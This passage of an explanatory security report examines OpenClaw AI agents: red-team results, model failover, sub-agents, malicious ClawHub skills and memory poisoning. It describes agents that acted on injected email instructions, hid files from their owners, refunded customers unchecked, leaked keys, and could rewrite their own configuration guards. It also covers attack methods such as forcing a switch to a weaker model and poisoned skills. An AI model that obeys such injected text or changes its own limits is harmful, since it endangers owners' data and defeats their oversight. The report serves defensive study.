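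The agents also resisted some attacks. More than fourteen variations of ordinary tricks failed, including encoded instructions, commands inside an image and fake administrator tags. An agent refused to forge an email's sender address, and Jarvis would not alter stored messages even after a researcher argued that its access to the files allowed it to. One agent also warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both.

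These successes are weak evidence of safety. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded just by using a new channel. The agents' failures are better evidence, because one example shows that a failure is possible, but they do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Some details may also change, since the *Suggestions* page on the Agents of Chaos website collects proposed corrections that came from checking the paper against its chat and session logs.

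### Was the test fair to OpenClaw?

In OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, which has figures up to 30 April 2026, Peter Steinberger objects that the team ran the software "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails", with broad shell access and no sandboxing. Sudo is a command that gives a program administrator rights. He thinks the paper presented its results as what users get from a normal installation, and notes that it has since added a short acknowledgement that guardrails were disabled. He also argues that OpenClaw is meant for "one trusted person per agent". If the owner shares an agent with untrustworthy people, those people can use its tools too, which he regards as the intended design and not a hidden flaw in authentication.

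He is right that the team chose to give the agents administrator rights, but he is less fair about how the team presented this. The February version of the paper already described the unrestricted shell access, the administrator rights and the absence of tool restrictions in its account of the setup. It also said that it was not intended to criticise an unfinished product. But someone who read only the abstract would have learned that the agents could run shell commands in a "realistic" deployment, not that the team had removed restrictions.

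His objection to the broad shell access and the missing sandbox is weaker, because ordinary installations also gave agents a lot of power. Shapira and colleagues, who worked from the documentation for a February release, write that an agent on a personal machine has default access to all local files, credentials and services. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a separate review of OpenClaw's code from the same month, also found that OpenClaw had broad powers over the host computer and that its default agent could run programs.

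According to the May 2026 guide, commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, and this is intentional. The guide appeared about three months after the study, so approvals may have worked differently in February. Still, the test agents were better contained in one respect than an agent on someone's laptop, because each had a virtual machine that contained none of its owner's personal files.

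Steinberger's argument about who should use an agent is much stronger. The team deliberately let other people talk to each agent and then tested whether the model would favour the owner. Under OpenClaw's rules, all of those people could use the agent's tools from the start. If each agent had accepted Discord messages only from its owner's permanent account number, most of the Discord attacks could not have begun. The study therefore provides little evidence about a private agent that only its owner can message.

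The study is more relevant to agents with a public mailbox. The test agents answered routine emails by themselves, and this alone made some of the failures possible. One researcher emailed two agents and asked them to remember all their conversations with her. Without telling the owner, each agent created a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent about ten emails with large attachments, which made the mail server stop working.

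Restricting Discord to one trusted person would not have prevented this, because the model would still have treated a stranger's email as a request. A sandbox would have been only a partial fix, since an agent that handles mail has to be able to read it and could still disclose it. Steinberger's rule covers who may command an agent, but not how the agent should treat everyone else who can write to it.

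### From one person to a team

"One trusted person per agent" was already stricter than OpenClaw's written guidance. The May 2026 guide allowed a company team to share an agent, and Steinberger's post mentions that companies were running OpenClaw in production. Since then, the project has added shared sessions and named operator roles, so "one trusted group per gateway" now describes the design better.

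Even with the new features, it is not safe to share a gateway with an untrustworthy person. OpenClaw describes the roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", meaning that they are not designed to protect one customer's or group's data from another. Shared sessions weaken the roles further, because by default anyone who steers a colleague's run can influence actions that use the colleague's permissions.

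A trusted group is also harder to maintain than a single trusted person, because its membership changes. In the earlier example, a colleague who leaves the company can still command the team agent as long as their account works and stays on the allowlist. If the owner has set the Slack channel to accept requests from every member, a contractor who joins can also command the agent without the owner deciding to allow it. When OpenClaw's security audit finds an agent that has tools and is open to everyone, OpenClaw tells operators to fix that problem first.

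## How is authority divided among models, agents and devices?

Changing an agent's model can make the agent more dangerous, even after the operator has settled who may command it. In OpenClaw, the model is a separate setting from the agent's tools, accounts and permissions. If the operator moves a mail agent from an expensive model to a cheap one, the cheap model can open the same mailbox and run the same commands from its first turn.

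### Changing the model

The operator sets a default model for the gateway and can choose others for particular agents or scheduled jobs. Users can also switch models partway through a conversation.

OpenClaw makes some switches between models automatically. According to its *Model failover*, when a provider rejects requests because too many have arrived, OpenClaw makes up to ten attempts, then tries another account with the same provider if there is one. If that fails too, it moves to the next model on the operator's list of backups, which may belong to a different company. The next turn starts with the preferred model again. The status display shows which model answered, but by then the backup may already have sent an email or run a command.

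If a user has picked a specific model for the session and it fails, OpenClaw reports the failure rather than switching to another model. An agent with its own model setting also has no backup unless the operator lists one for it. A scheduled job, however, uses the general backup list by default, even if the job names its own model, so OpenClaw can switch models when nobody is watching.

If an OpenAI model declines a request under OpenAI's cybersecurity policy, OpenClaw may also switch to Daybreak Blue, another OpenAI model, and retry the request once. It does this only if the retry cannot repeat an action and nobody has locked the choice of model. Operators can turn the feature off.

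An agent can change models too. OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes a tool that lets an agent running with the owner's authority choose a new model for its own session or another session it can see. OpenClaw reverses the change if the new model is unusable, for example because the account has no credit, but not if the model is just weaker.

A weaker model may follow malicious instructions that a stronger one would ignore. Suppose an attacker sends an email instructing the mail agent to forward a contract to an outside address. With the same mailbox, sending tool and list of permitted senders, a strong model might mention the odd request in its summary, while a weak one might send the contract.

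OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that smaller and older models are easier to manipulate and advises against giving them tools or untrusted mail. In an informal test described in ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, a leading model caught every attack the author tried, but cheaper models with the same agent and skill caught them less reliably.

An outsider might be able to cause the switch by flooding a public mailbox until the preferred provider's quota runs out, so that the backup model reads the next email. An operator can prevent this by having no backup, or reduce the risk by choosing one that resists manipulation about as well as the preferred model. Permissions can also depend on the model. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, tool rules can name a provider or a single model, so an operator could let the preferred model run commands and deny that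 tool to the backup.

### What each provider receives

A model provider receives everything in the context window, including any emails and files the agent has opened. It also receives the list of tools the model may call, which omits tools the operator has denied, according to OpenClaw's *Tools*.

A model keeps nothing between outputs, so a backup model can continue a conversation only if OpenClaw sends it the earlier text. If another company runs the backup, OpenClaw can end up sending that company private material during a short outage, even though the owner meant to share it only with the first company. An operator who cares about this should choose backup providers as carefully as the main one.

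OpenClaw can store passwords and keys in its settings and use them without showing them to the model, so they need not reach any provider. But if the agent opens a file that contains a password, the password enters the context window with the rest of the file. Other agents can then see it if they use the tool for reading another session's history. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation said that this tool removed text that looked like a credential, but OpenClaw now returns such text unmasked. If two agents use different providers, a password from one agent's conversation can therefore reach the other's provider.

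Running the model on the owner's hardware prevents model companies from seeing the context window, although the agent's tools still send data to websites and messaging services. But models small enough for a home computer are usually easier to manipulate, so the agent could be more likely to disclose the owner's private files to a stranger.

Language models use special markers to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and their own replies. Some software for running self-hosted models treats these markers as genuine even when they appear inside an email, so the sender could make part of the email look like the operator's instructions. OpenClaw removes the common markers from outside material before the model reads it, and large hosted providers do their own filtering.

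it-huset's *Feature Atlas*, a third-party guide, lists an experimental OpenClaw mode that takes the browser, scheduling and messaging tools away from weaker local models. Its purpose is to shorten the prompt, but it also reduces what an attacker could do by deceiving the model.

### The model as an untrusted party

OpenClaw's security advice tells operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to consider the model. At that point, they should "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage this could do. A strong model helps, but it should not be the only protection against harm the operator could not accept.

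This position also determines which bug reports OpenClaw accepts. OpenClaw acts on a report that some text deceived the model only if the report also shows that the deceived model got past a login, a policy or a sandbox.

The ShiftMag article takes nearly the opposite view, that the security of these systems "lives at the model layer" and not in their architecture. This is closer to the truth for an installation with default settings. It has no sandbox and no command approvals, so little besides the model's judgement prevents a hostile email from triggering a harmful command. OpenClaw's principle is good advice, but it describes an installation whose operator has turned those protections on.

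The principle also fails if the model can change its own limits, as it could in OpenClaw before version 2026.4.23. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes the flaw, numbered GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr. OpenClaw gave agents a tool for changing the gateway's settings, but only in runs with the owner's authority. An owner could use it, for example, to have the agent answer in a group only when someone mentions it.

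The tool compared each proposed change with a list of forbidden settings that the developers maintained by hand. OpenClaw gained new settings faster than the developers updated the list. As a result, hostile text could lead a model to change how commands ran, how the gateway connected to the network, where it forwarded credentials and what the operator's policies allowed. OpenClaw saved these changes, so they could survive a restart and remain in force long after the text had left the context window.

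The fix replaced the list of forbidden changes with a list of permitted ones. An agent can now use the tool to change only a few prompt and model settings and the rule about mentions. OpenClaw rejects any other change before the request reaches the gateway.

Forgetting to update a forbidden list is more dangerous than forgetting to update a permitted list. Suppose OpenClaw adds a setting that sends the agent's web traffic through another server. If nobody adds it to the forbidden list, a deceived agent can redirect the traffic to an attacker. With a permitted list, the same oversight means the owner has to change the setting by hand, an inconvenience that somebody will probably report.

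The GitHub Advisory Database rates the flaw as high severity even though only the owner's runs could use the tool. The rating makes sense if the model is untrusted, because a hostile email can influence a run that the owner started.

The fix permits changes to some model settings, so a deceived agent might still be able to choose a model that is easier to deceive. The list of permitted changes also applies only to this tool, so an agent outside a sandbox may still be able to edit the settings file with a shell command.

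### Sub-agents and messages between agents

An agent can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, a background run with its own session that reports back when it finishes. By default, a sub-agent inherits the caller's model and tool restrictions. It also inherits the caller's sandbox, and OpenClaw does not let a sandboxed session start a sub-agent that would run outside a sandbox.

Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives default limits of five levels and five active sub-agents per session. A sub-agent keeps the permissions the sender had when it started, even if an operator reduces the sender's permissions while it is working. Changes to restrictions on the whole gateway or on the agent do apply to sub-agents that are already running, so they are the better way to stop something urgently.

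Operators can give all sub-agents a cheaper model by default to save money on long research tasks. But sub-agents often read unfamiliar web pages, so the weakest model may end up reading the most dangerous text. The sub-agent then sends its findings to the main agent, which may have many more tools.

OpenClaw recommends a safer version of this arrangement, in which a separate agent with no tools, or only read access, summarises untrusted material for the main agent. Hostile text that deceives the summarising agent cannot make it run a command. That agent could still repeat the hostile instruction in its summary, so the main agent's own limits still matter.

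According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, ordinary background sub-agents cannot message people or other sessions. An agent can also create visible sub-agents, whose conversations the user can open and continue. OpenClaw treats these as normal sessions, so they get the messaging tools by default.

Agents can also send messages to existing sessions. The message starts a run that uses the receiving agent's tools, subject to the permissions of whoever made the original request. OpenClaw labels the message as coming from another session rather than a user, but the receiving model still has to interpret it correctly. Security engineers call this danger the confused deputy problem, in which a program with little authority gets one with more authority to act for it.

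When several people have taken part in a run within a shared session, the model can choose which participant's authority a session tool uses. According to OpenClaw, this choice does not show that the participant requested or approved the action. Someone investigating an incident would therefore need to check both who wrote the request and whose authority the agent used.

Claude Code has a similar feature for one user's own sessions, with messaging on by default where available. A message contains only text that the sending model writes, and Anthropic specifies that it never includes the sender's conversation history or files. OpenClaw's default is broader because it also gives access to conversation history.

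### Devices and shared credentials

Agents can act on a phone or another computer once it is paired with the gateway as a node. OpenClaw's *Nodes* lists capabilities such as running commands, taking photos, finding the device's location and showing notifications. A node can also run a local model for the gateway. The gateway still receives the chat messages, so pairing a phone does not create a second entry point for Telegram or WhatsApp.

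OpenClaw requires administrator rights to approve a node, or connected device, that can run commands. Once the operator approves the pairing, the device keeps that ability whenever it reconnects. Some computers can pair without a prompt. By default, the gateway tries to log in to the new device over SSH, a standard remote-access method, and approves the pairing if it finds the device's key in the operator's account there.

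OpenClaw restricts some phone and computer functions more than running commands. Taking photos, recording the screen, adding contacts and sending text messages each need a separate permission, even after the device is paired. This protects a phone well, since the agent has few other ways to use those functions. It protects a laptop less, because an agent that can run commands there may be able to read the same contacts or messages from files.

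OpenClaw treats the gateway and its nodes as a single area of trust, so pairing a work laptop with a family gateway in effect brings the laptop inside the family's trust boundary. The node's own approval policy can still stop a command, but it is meant to catch commands the operator didn't intend to allow, not to protect hostile users from each other.

Agents share credentials too. Each agent can have its own accounts with model providers, but OpenClaw also lets it use the gateway's shared accounts when its own are missing or fail. According to OpenClaw, no setting can prevent this. A small company might give an agent for temporary staff its own provider account with a low spending limit. Once that account ran out of credit, the agent could continue on the company's main account, so the limit would not cap its total costs.

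This sharing does not normally reveal the keys to the agent, since the gateway uses them on its behalf. But an agent running outside a sandbox might be able to find them on disk, because OpenClaw stores them in a database on the gateway's machine.

### Two agents on one gateway

In the earlier example, an owner has a personal agent for private files and a team agent for Slack and the public mailbox. The personal agent runs outside a sandbox on a strong model, and the team agent runs in a sandbox on a cheaper one. The owner has left all session settings at their defaults.

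The default setting, `all`, opens every session to every agent. The sandbox overrides it for the team agent, which can reach only its current session and any sessions it has started. If a hostile email tricks the team agent into trying to search the owner's conversations or ask the personal agent for a file, OpenClaw blocks the attempt.

The personal agent has no such limit. Suppose the owner asks it what customers complained about this week, and it looks through the team agent's conversations. By default it receives the messages without the results of tool calls, so it would see the team agent's summary of an email but not the email itself. It can also request the tool results. Either way, a stranger's words can reach the context window of an agent with private files and an unrestricted shell, even though the sandbox stops the team agent from sending them there.

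OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes narrower settings. The owner can change session visibility from `all` to `agent`, which confines the personal agent to its own conversations. If the personal agent still needs to ask the team agent questions, the owner can add a send-only rule that lets it send a request and receive the answer, but not browse the team's history.

| Action | Team agent without a sandbox, default settings | Team agent in a sandbox, default settings | Sandbox and `agent` visibility | Sandbox, `agent` visibility and a send-only rule |
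|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team agent reads the personal agent's conversations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Team agent starts a message to the personal agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Personal agent reads the team agent's conversations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Personal agent starts a message to the team agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The send-only rule is safest when the agent with more authority messages the one with less. If an unsandboxed team agent were allowed to message the personal agent, a deceived model could send it a request for private files without reading any history. OpenClaw warns that the receiving agent may still disclose data or act on such a request. Even in the safer direction, the reply may contain a hostile instruction, because it comes from a model that processes mail from strangers.

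An owner who set up two agents early in 2026 may not expect OpenClaw's current defaults, which allow wider access. In February, OpenClaw limited each agent by default to its current session and the sessions it had started, and reading another agent's conversations required a separate setting. The wider default fits OpenClaw's rule of one trust boundary per gateway, and its security audit lists ordinary use of several agents as information, not a warning. This default suits an owner whose agents all do similar work, but not one who created a second agent to handle untrusted mail.

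These settings control only the session tools. The personal agent can still run commands on the gateway's machine, where OpenClaw stores every conversation in a database, so it may be able to read the team's conversations. To prevent that, the owner could put the personal agent in a sandbox as well, or run the two agents on separate gateways under different operating system accounts.

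## What happens when a skill, plugin or outside tool is added?

The damage an add-on can do depends on what it contains, where it runs and whose privileges it uses. A malicious plugin can harm two agents even if they are in separate sandboxes, because plugins run in the gateway that serves both. A malicious skill in one agent's workspace has a narrower reach.

### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

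According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a skill's folder needs only one file, `SKILL.md`, with a name and a short description at the top and the instructions below. The instructions in an invoicing skill might cover where to find unpaid invoices, how long to wait before sending a reminder and what tone to use. The folder can also hold scripts, which the agent runs like any other command.

A skill has no privileges of its own. The model reads it and makes tool calls, so a skill can do only what the agent can do. That is fairly little if the agent can only search the web. With OpenClaw's default settings, a skill could lead the agent to do most of what the agent's owner could do at the keyboard.

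In OpenClaw, a plugin has the gateway's privileges. A calendar plugin could therefore read the gateway's stored conversations without the model making a tool call, and the rules on the agent's tools would not stop it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills to applications that a user installs and plugins to extensions that run with the system's privileges. In the paper's tests of malicious plugins on platforms without extra hardening, every attack succeeded, whichever model the agent used.

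OpenClaw's security policy gives an installed plugin the same trust as local code on the gateway's machine. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, records that this trust includes running commands. OpenClaw does not count an installed plugin's ability to read secret files as a flaw. A researcher would have to show, for example, that the plugin loaded without permission.

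OpenClaw can start an MCP server on the gateway's machine or connect to one on someone else's. Unlike a plugin, which runs inside the gateway, a local server runs in its own process. It may still be able to read the owner's files if it runs under the owner's account. A remote server receives whatever the agent sends it and can misuse any account the owner has connected to it, but it cannot open the owner's files directly.

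Both kinds of server return text that the model reads, so either could deliver a prompt injection. OpenClaw lets an operator expose only some of a server's tools and deny others in a particular session. *MCP Servers*, a third-party guide, notes that OpenClaw's command for adding a server contacts the server before saving the entry. This check catches a mistyped address but not a malicious server, which would also respond.

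| | Skill | Plugin | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Written instructions, sometimes scripts | Program code, sometimes with skills included | A program that offers tools or data |
| Where it runs | The model reads the text, and scripts run where the agent's commands run | Inside the gateway process | In its own process on the gateway's machine, or on another computer |
| Privileges | The agent's | The gateway's | Locally, usually those of the account that runs it; remotely, the access its user has granted |
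| Main way to limit it | Restrict the agent's tools and use a sandbox | Decide whether to install and enable it | Expose fewer tools and grant less account access |

Packages can mix these kinds, so someone who installs a plugin for its instructions also gets its code. OpenClaw's browser plugin, for instance, includes a skill that explains how to carry out a task across several web pages.

### From ClawHub to the context window

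ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry for skills and plugins. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* says that publishing is open and that public listings are scanned and moderated. Each listing shows the package's owner, latest version, required permissions or settings, and scan result.

When a user installs a skill, OpenClaw copies it into the agent's workspace by default. The user can instead put it in a shared folder, where all local agents can find it unless the operator restricts them. OpenClaw can install skills from the ClawHub and skills.sh registries, Git repositories and local folders, but its update command works only for skills from ClawHub.

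If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw normally uses the one in the workspace. A downloaded skill named `github` could therefore replace the `github` skill that came with OpenClaw. OpenClaw logs a warning when this happens, but an owner who uses the agent only through Telegram may never see it.

OpenClaw next checks whether the skill can work on this installation. A skill can declare that it needs macOS, a particular program or an API key, and OpenClaw leaves it out if something is missing. The operator can also list which skills each agent may see. The list only controls what OpenClaw shows the model, so an agent with an unrestricted shell might still open the files of a skill that isn't on it.

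Sources disagree about when OpenClaw loads a skill's full instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues write that it puts the whole instruction file into the context window when a session starts. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the window initially holds only a list of skill names, descriptions and locations, and the model reads a skill's full file when it needs it. *Skills & Tools*, a third-party guide to the code from April 2026, describes the same arrangement. Suwansathit and colleagues' paper is from the same month, so a later change to OpenClaw probably does not explain the difference.

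OpenClaw estimates four characters to a token, so loading the full text of twenty 12,000-character skills would take up about 60,000 tokens, nearly all of the 64,000-token window that OpenClaw 2.0 allows for local models. An entry in the skill list takes up about 24 tokens plus the length of its name, description and location. If the list is still too long, OpenClaw shortens the descriptions or leaves them out, and the agent can use a search tool to find skills that no longer fit.

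The model usually chooses which skill to read based on a description written by the skill's publisher. If a user names a skill in a message, OpenClaw tells the model to read it before acting. Because skills load on demand, a malicious skill can do less harm if nobody uses it, since the model sees only its entry in the list. But its publisher can write a description broad enough to match many requests, and could try to put an instruction in the description itself.

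A skill can change after the owner has read it. OpenClaw watches the skill folders for changes, and an existing session normally gets the new version on its next turn. Updating a plugin requires restarting the gateway.

### Who decides to install something?

Normally a person adds the skill, plugin or outside tool, either from the command line or in OpenClaw's browser app. The owner can also install a plugin by sending a chat command, if the operator has turned that feature on. The tool that agents use to search for skills covers only those already installed, and it cannot search ClawHub or install anything.

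According to OpenClaw's plugin documentation from May 2026, if someone explicitly installs a plugin that the operator has forbidden, OpenClaw's installer removes it from the list of forbidden plugins. The list prevents a plugin from loading by accident, but a team cannot rely on it to stop a colleague who has permission to install plugins.

An agent with an unrestricted shell may not need the search tool, because it could run OpenClaw's installer or an ordinary package manager itself. A skill can give the agent a reason to do so by listing other programs that the skill depends on. OpenClaw can install these dependencies from several sources, including direct downloads and Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs. For a download, the skill's author may supply a checksum, but OpenClaw does not require one. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that reveals whether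 the file has changed. A skill that is just a page of instructions can therefore bring in several programs from places that the person installing it never looked at.

Operators who want firmer control can write an install policy, a program that OpenClaw runs before it installs or updates a skill or installs a dependency. The program receives information about the package and the location of its files. If the program fails to return a valid decision, OpenClaw blocks the installation.

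An agent could also add plugins or outside tools by changing settings. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20. The guard on the agent's settings tool did not cover the settings for enabling plugins or for MCP servers, so a deceived model could have changed both. OpenClaw fixed this shortly before it abandoned its list of forbidden settings.

### Skills that the agent writes

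An agent can also write a skill for itself, and the default has moved quickly towards letting it do so without approval. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, from May 2026, described the feature as experimental and off by default. In June, OpenClaw presented it as a way to review draft skills before they took effect, noting that a skill "is not just Markdown" because it changes the agent's future behaviour. According to later release notes, OpenClaw removed approval prompts it considered redundant. A third-party guide, *Skill Workshop*, dates the end of the old approval process to a test release in October.

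According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Skill Workshop*, learning is on by default and every change applies immediately. After difficult work with several steps, the agent may save the method as a skill. OpenClaw also reviews a conversation in the background after ten passes through the model and saves anything it considers worth keeping. If an owner spends an afternoon helping the agent deploy a website, the agent may deploy the next one by following a saved procedure that the owner has never read.

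The owner can undo a change to a skill, because OpenClaw keeps the ten newest earlier versions of each one. But the owner has to know about the change first, and OpenClaw shows background changes in its browser app without announcing them in messaging apps by default. The operator's list of which skills an agent may see also does not apply to learned skills, so an agent given an empty list may still have skills.

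OpenClaw won't save a skill if its scanner finds a critical problem, such as a password in the text, and it doesn't give the skill-writing tool to agents in a sandbox. An operator can have background reviews save drafts for approval, or turn the reviews off. Even then, the agent can write a skill when a user asks it to.

Reviewing drafts would be the more cautious default, since an undo button helps only after someone notices the problem. But busy owners may let drafts pile up, and OpenClaw stops saving new ones when fifty are waiting.

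### The false Yahoo Finance skill

The best-documented attack through a skill relied on an owner following instructions. In early 2026, someone published a skill on ClawHub that claimed to fetch stock data from Yahoo Finance. Suwansathit and colleagues examined it and found that it had no finance functions.

In the skill's instructions, the attacker wrote that it needed a helper program, with a name very similar to OpenClaw's, and that stock data would not work without it. The instructions directed Windows users to a download and Mac users to a web page with an installation command to copy. This looked like the notices about missing dependencies in many legitimate skills.

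When an owner asked for a share price, the agent's only role was to pass on text saying that the helper was missing and how to get it. If the owner followed the instructions, the malware ran on their computer with their privileges.

OpenClaw checks the commands that the agent asks it to run. Here a person ran the program in a separate window, so there was no tool call to check, and neither turning on approvals nor sandboxing the agent would have helped. Suwansathit and colleagues write in their abstract that the malware executes "entirely within the LLM context", which is misleading because, by their own account, the user started it outside the agent.

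If an agent with a shell had followed the instructions itself, OpenClaw's checks would have applied, but their default settings would have let the command run.

The attacker also made the skill hard to scan. Its folder contained directions to a harmful program but not the program itself, so a scanner that looked only for malicious code in the folder would have found none. The Windows files appeared to be encrypted, and the Mac command showed a plausible web address but hid a second step that fetched a script from elsewhere.

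The attack worked because people trusted the agent more than they would a stranger's web page. The agent could not distinguish a third party's instructions from its owner's. The most useful check for an owner is to treat any request to download a helper program as a separate decision and to look for that program on its maker's site.

### How many malicious skills were there?

The Yahoo Finance skill resembled many others from the same weeks. In a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc, attackers disguised malicious skills as cryptocurrency wallets, trading bots, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and add-ons for office accounts. According to an overview of OpenClaw on Read the Docs, the main payloads were Atomic macOS Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs, and tools that collect credentials on Windows. The attackers also manipulated ClawHub's rankings and got a malicious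 skill to first place.

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 341 to 1,184. Koi Security reported the lower figure in early February 2026, after auditing 2,857 skills, and attributed 335 of the 341 to ClawHavoc. The higher figure comes from a later count by Antiy, a Chinese security company. Niu and colleagues repeat it in their June paper but did not do the count themselves.

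The two totals can both be right. Koi Security checked the registry at one moment and found that about 12% of the skills it examined were malicious. Antiy's total seems to cover skills that appeared over a longer period, including some that ClawHub had already removed. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the roughly 3,000 skills that the Read the Docs overview counts on ClawHub in May would therefore mix listings from different dates, and the result, nearly 40%, could greatly overstate the risk of picking a skill at random.

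The same overview gives a third figure that often appears beside these two, a "prompt injection rate" of 36% across all the skills that researchers audited. That is three times the share that Koi Security called malicious. The 36% rate and Koi's share cannot be measuring the same thing. A skill is a set of instructions to a model, so an auditor has to decide which instructions count as an injection, and a careless author can write something that looks like one.

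The totals don't measure how many people were harmed. One publisher can upload hundreds of nearly identical skills that hardly anyone installs, while a single top-ranked skill may reach thousands of people. Download numbers are also poor evidence of how many victims there were, because attackers can inflate them.

Security advisories give an even less complete picture. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 28 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories (about 6%) under plugins and skills. But an advisory describes a flaw in OpenClaw's software, such as one that let a plugin write files outside its own folder during installation. A malicious skill that a user installs through the normal process doesn't rely on such a flaw, so it usually gets no advisory.

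### Scanning and false alarms

ClawHub's first major response came on 7 February, when OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, would scan every published skill. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. OpenClaw told users that a clean scan did not mean a skill was safe.

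Antivirus programs are good at recognising known malware but less suited to catching written instructions to download malware from somewhere else. ClawHub later added its own system, ClawScan, which examines the whole package as an agent would use it. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan's review includes the instructions, declared permissions and files, along with the results from VirusTotal and from SkillSpector, a scanner made by NVIDIA. Such a review could in principle detect that a finance skill has no finance functions and tells the user to install an unfamiliar program.

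An audit often gives advice instead of a verdict. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guide*, the audit page for a set of skills meant for ClawHub's own maintainers, finds no sign of a hidden purpose, but it warns that the moderation commands can affect real users and that one review feature can run with broad powers on the local machine. A maintainer may want those powers, but someone who installed the set out of curiosity should probably remove it.

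Under rules ClawHub adopted early in 2026, any signed-in user can report a skill, and ClawHub automatically hides it after more than three people have reported it. Moderators can restore the skill, delete it or ban its publisher. Automatic hiding is faster than waiting for a moderator, but four people acting together could temporarily hide a competitor's skill.

Scanning produces many false alarms. In one month of spring 2026, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 of these, nearly two thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. If each request took ten minutes, one person would have needed almost two working weeks to handle them all.

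Those numbers show that most of the moderators' cases came from the scanner's mistakes. They do not give the scanner's error rate, because OpenClaw did not publish how many skills it scanned or how many warnings were correct. Some authors with a false warning may not have appealed, and people who publish malware have less reason to. If warnings are often wrong, users learn to ignore them, including the ones about real malware.

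Plugins had a similar problem. In May, OpenClaw's installer scanned plugin code for dangerous patterns and stopped if any finding was critical. It also offered an override for false alarms. The override is reasonable for a developer who understands the finding, but a malicious package could include instructions to use it.

### What changes when the package is written in English

Ordinary package registries have many of the same problems. Almost anyone can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and attackers have used it to distribute malware for years. Niu and colleagues argue that skill marketplaces lack protections that package repositories have developed, such as code signing, review and sandboxing. They acknowledge that ordinary systems do not always turn these protections on. Their point about review is a little too strong for ClawHub, since OpenClaw had described ClawScan's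 reviews in May, before the paper appeared.

Their point about signing applied more strongly to skills than to plugins. When OpenClaw installs a plugin from npm, it fixes the exact version and checks that the package it receives matches the registry's record. If the two differ, it cancels the installation. In April, Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw copied skills into the workspace without verifying a signature or checksum. Users can now ask ClawHub to verify an installed skill, which can reveal a problem with a particular version. But a signature alone would not have exposed the Yahoo Finance skill, because users received exactly what its author had published.

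Written instructions are also harder to judge than code. A backup skill and a skill that steals files may both tell the agent to upload a folder to a certain address, differing only in who controls that address. A scanner that flags every such instruction will catch the thefts but also produce many false alarms. Attackers can also reword an instruction in many ways or break it up, and OpenClaw's release notes mention a fix for detecting injections split across several lines.

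A skill's effect also depends on which model reads it, whereas a program given the same input usually does the same thing on two similar computers. Even if a registry tests a skill with one model and finds no problem, an operator who uses a cheaper model still has reason to be careful.

One advantage of plain language is that an owner who cannot program can still read the skill. OpenClaw advises people to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. A reader would notice a skill that asks for a password it doesn't need, but is less likely to notice harmful instructions that look routine. A long skill with scripts and reference files can also take more effort to check than most people will put in.

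After installation, an owner may also be slow to hear about an honest mistake in a skill. OpenClaw has a public process for reporting flaws in its own code, but OpenClaw's *Security* tells researchers to report flaws in a third party's skill or plugin to its publisher, not through ClawHub's advisories. If the publisher has lost interest, the flaw may remain, and the people who installed the skill may never find out.

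## How can one message affect what the agent does later?

Skills and the notes an agent makes for itself stay on the computer until someone removes them. Both are part of the agent's persistent state, the files that survive a restart and shape later behaviour. An agent remembers its owner's preferences only because the platform saves them in such files and later loads them into the context window. An attacker who gets a sentence into one of these files can therefore influence conversations they have no part in, an attack called memory poisoning.

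### The files an agent reads again

OpenClaw keeps most of this state as text files in the agent's workspace. The owner can change them in a text editor, and the agent can change them with its ordinary file tools, often without being asked. An outsider normally cannot open the files, but can send text that leads the agent to edit them.

| File | Contents | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| `MEMORY.md` | Facts, preferences and commitments | Start of each session |
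| `USER.md` | Profile of the owner | Start of each session |
| `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md` | The agent's character, values and limits | Start of each session |
| `AGENTS.md` | Working rules | Start of each session |
| `TOOLS.md` | Notes on tools, accounts and usual procedures | Start of each session |
| Dated notes | Events of a particular day | When the agent looks them up |
| `HEARTBEAT.md` | Recurring tasks | During heartbeats |
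| Skills | Instructions and scripts | Names and descriptions first, the rest when needed |

OpenClaw stores cron jobs separately, and the model reads a job's instruction each time the job runs.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides this state into knowledge (`MEMORY.md`), identity (the profile, character and working rules) and capability (skills). In one test of false knowledge, a note recorded that the owner regularly issued refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded a batch of customers without checking. False identity entries can change whom the agent trusts. After the researchers listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, the agent sent the owner's keys there when asked to back up some settings. A poisoned skill may not need to persuade the model. One looked up internet addresses as described while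 its script deleted the agent's workspace in the background.

### From an email to a standing rule

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, tested an attack that starts with an ordinary email:

1. An outsider sends what looks like a notice from the IT department. It claims that mail sent with command-line programs must now include a blind copy to a certain archive address.
2. The owner asks the agent to read the unread mail and update its memory. Other emails in the inbox contain facts worth keeping, such as a project's code name.
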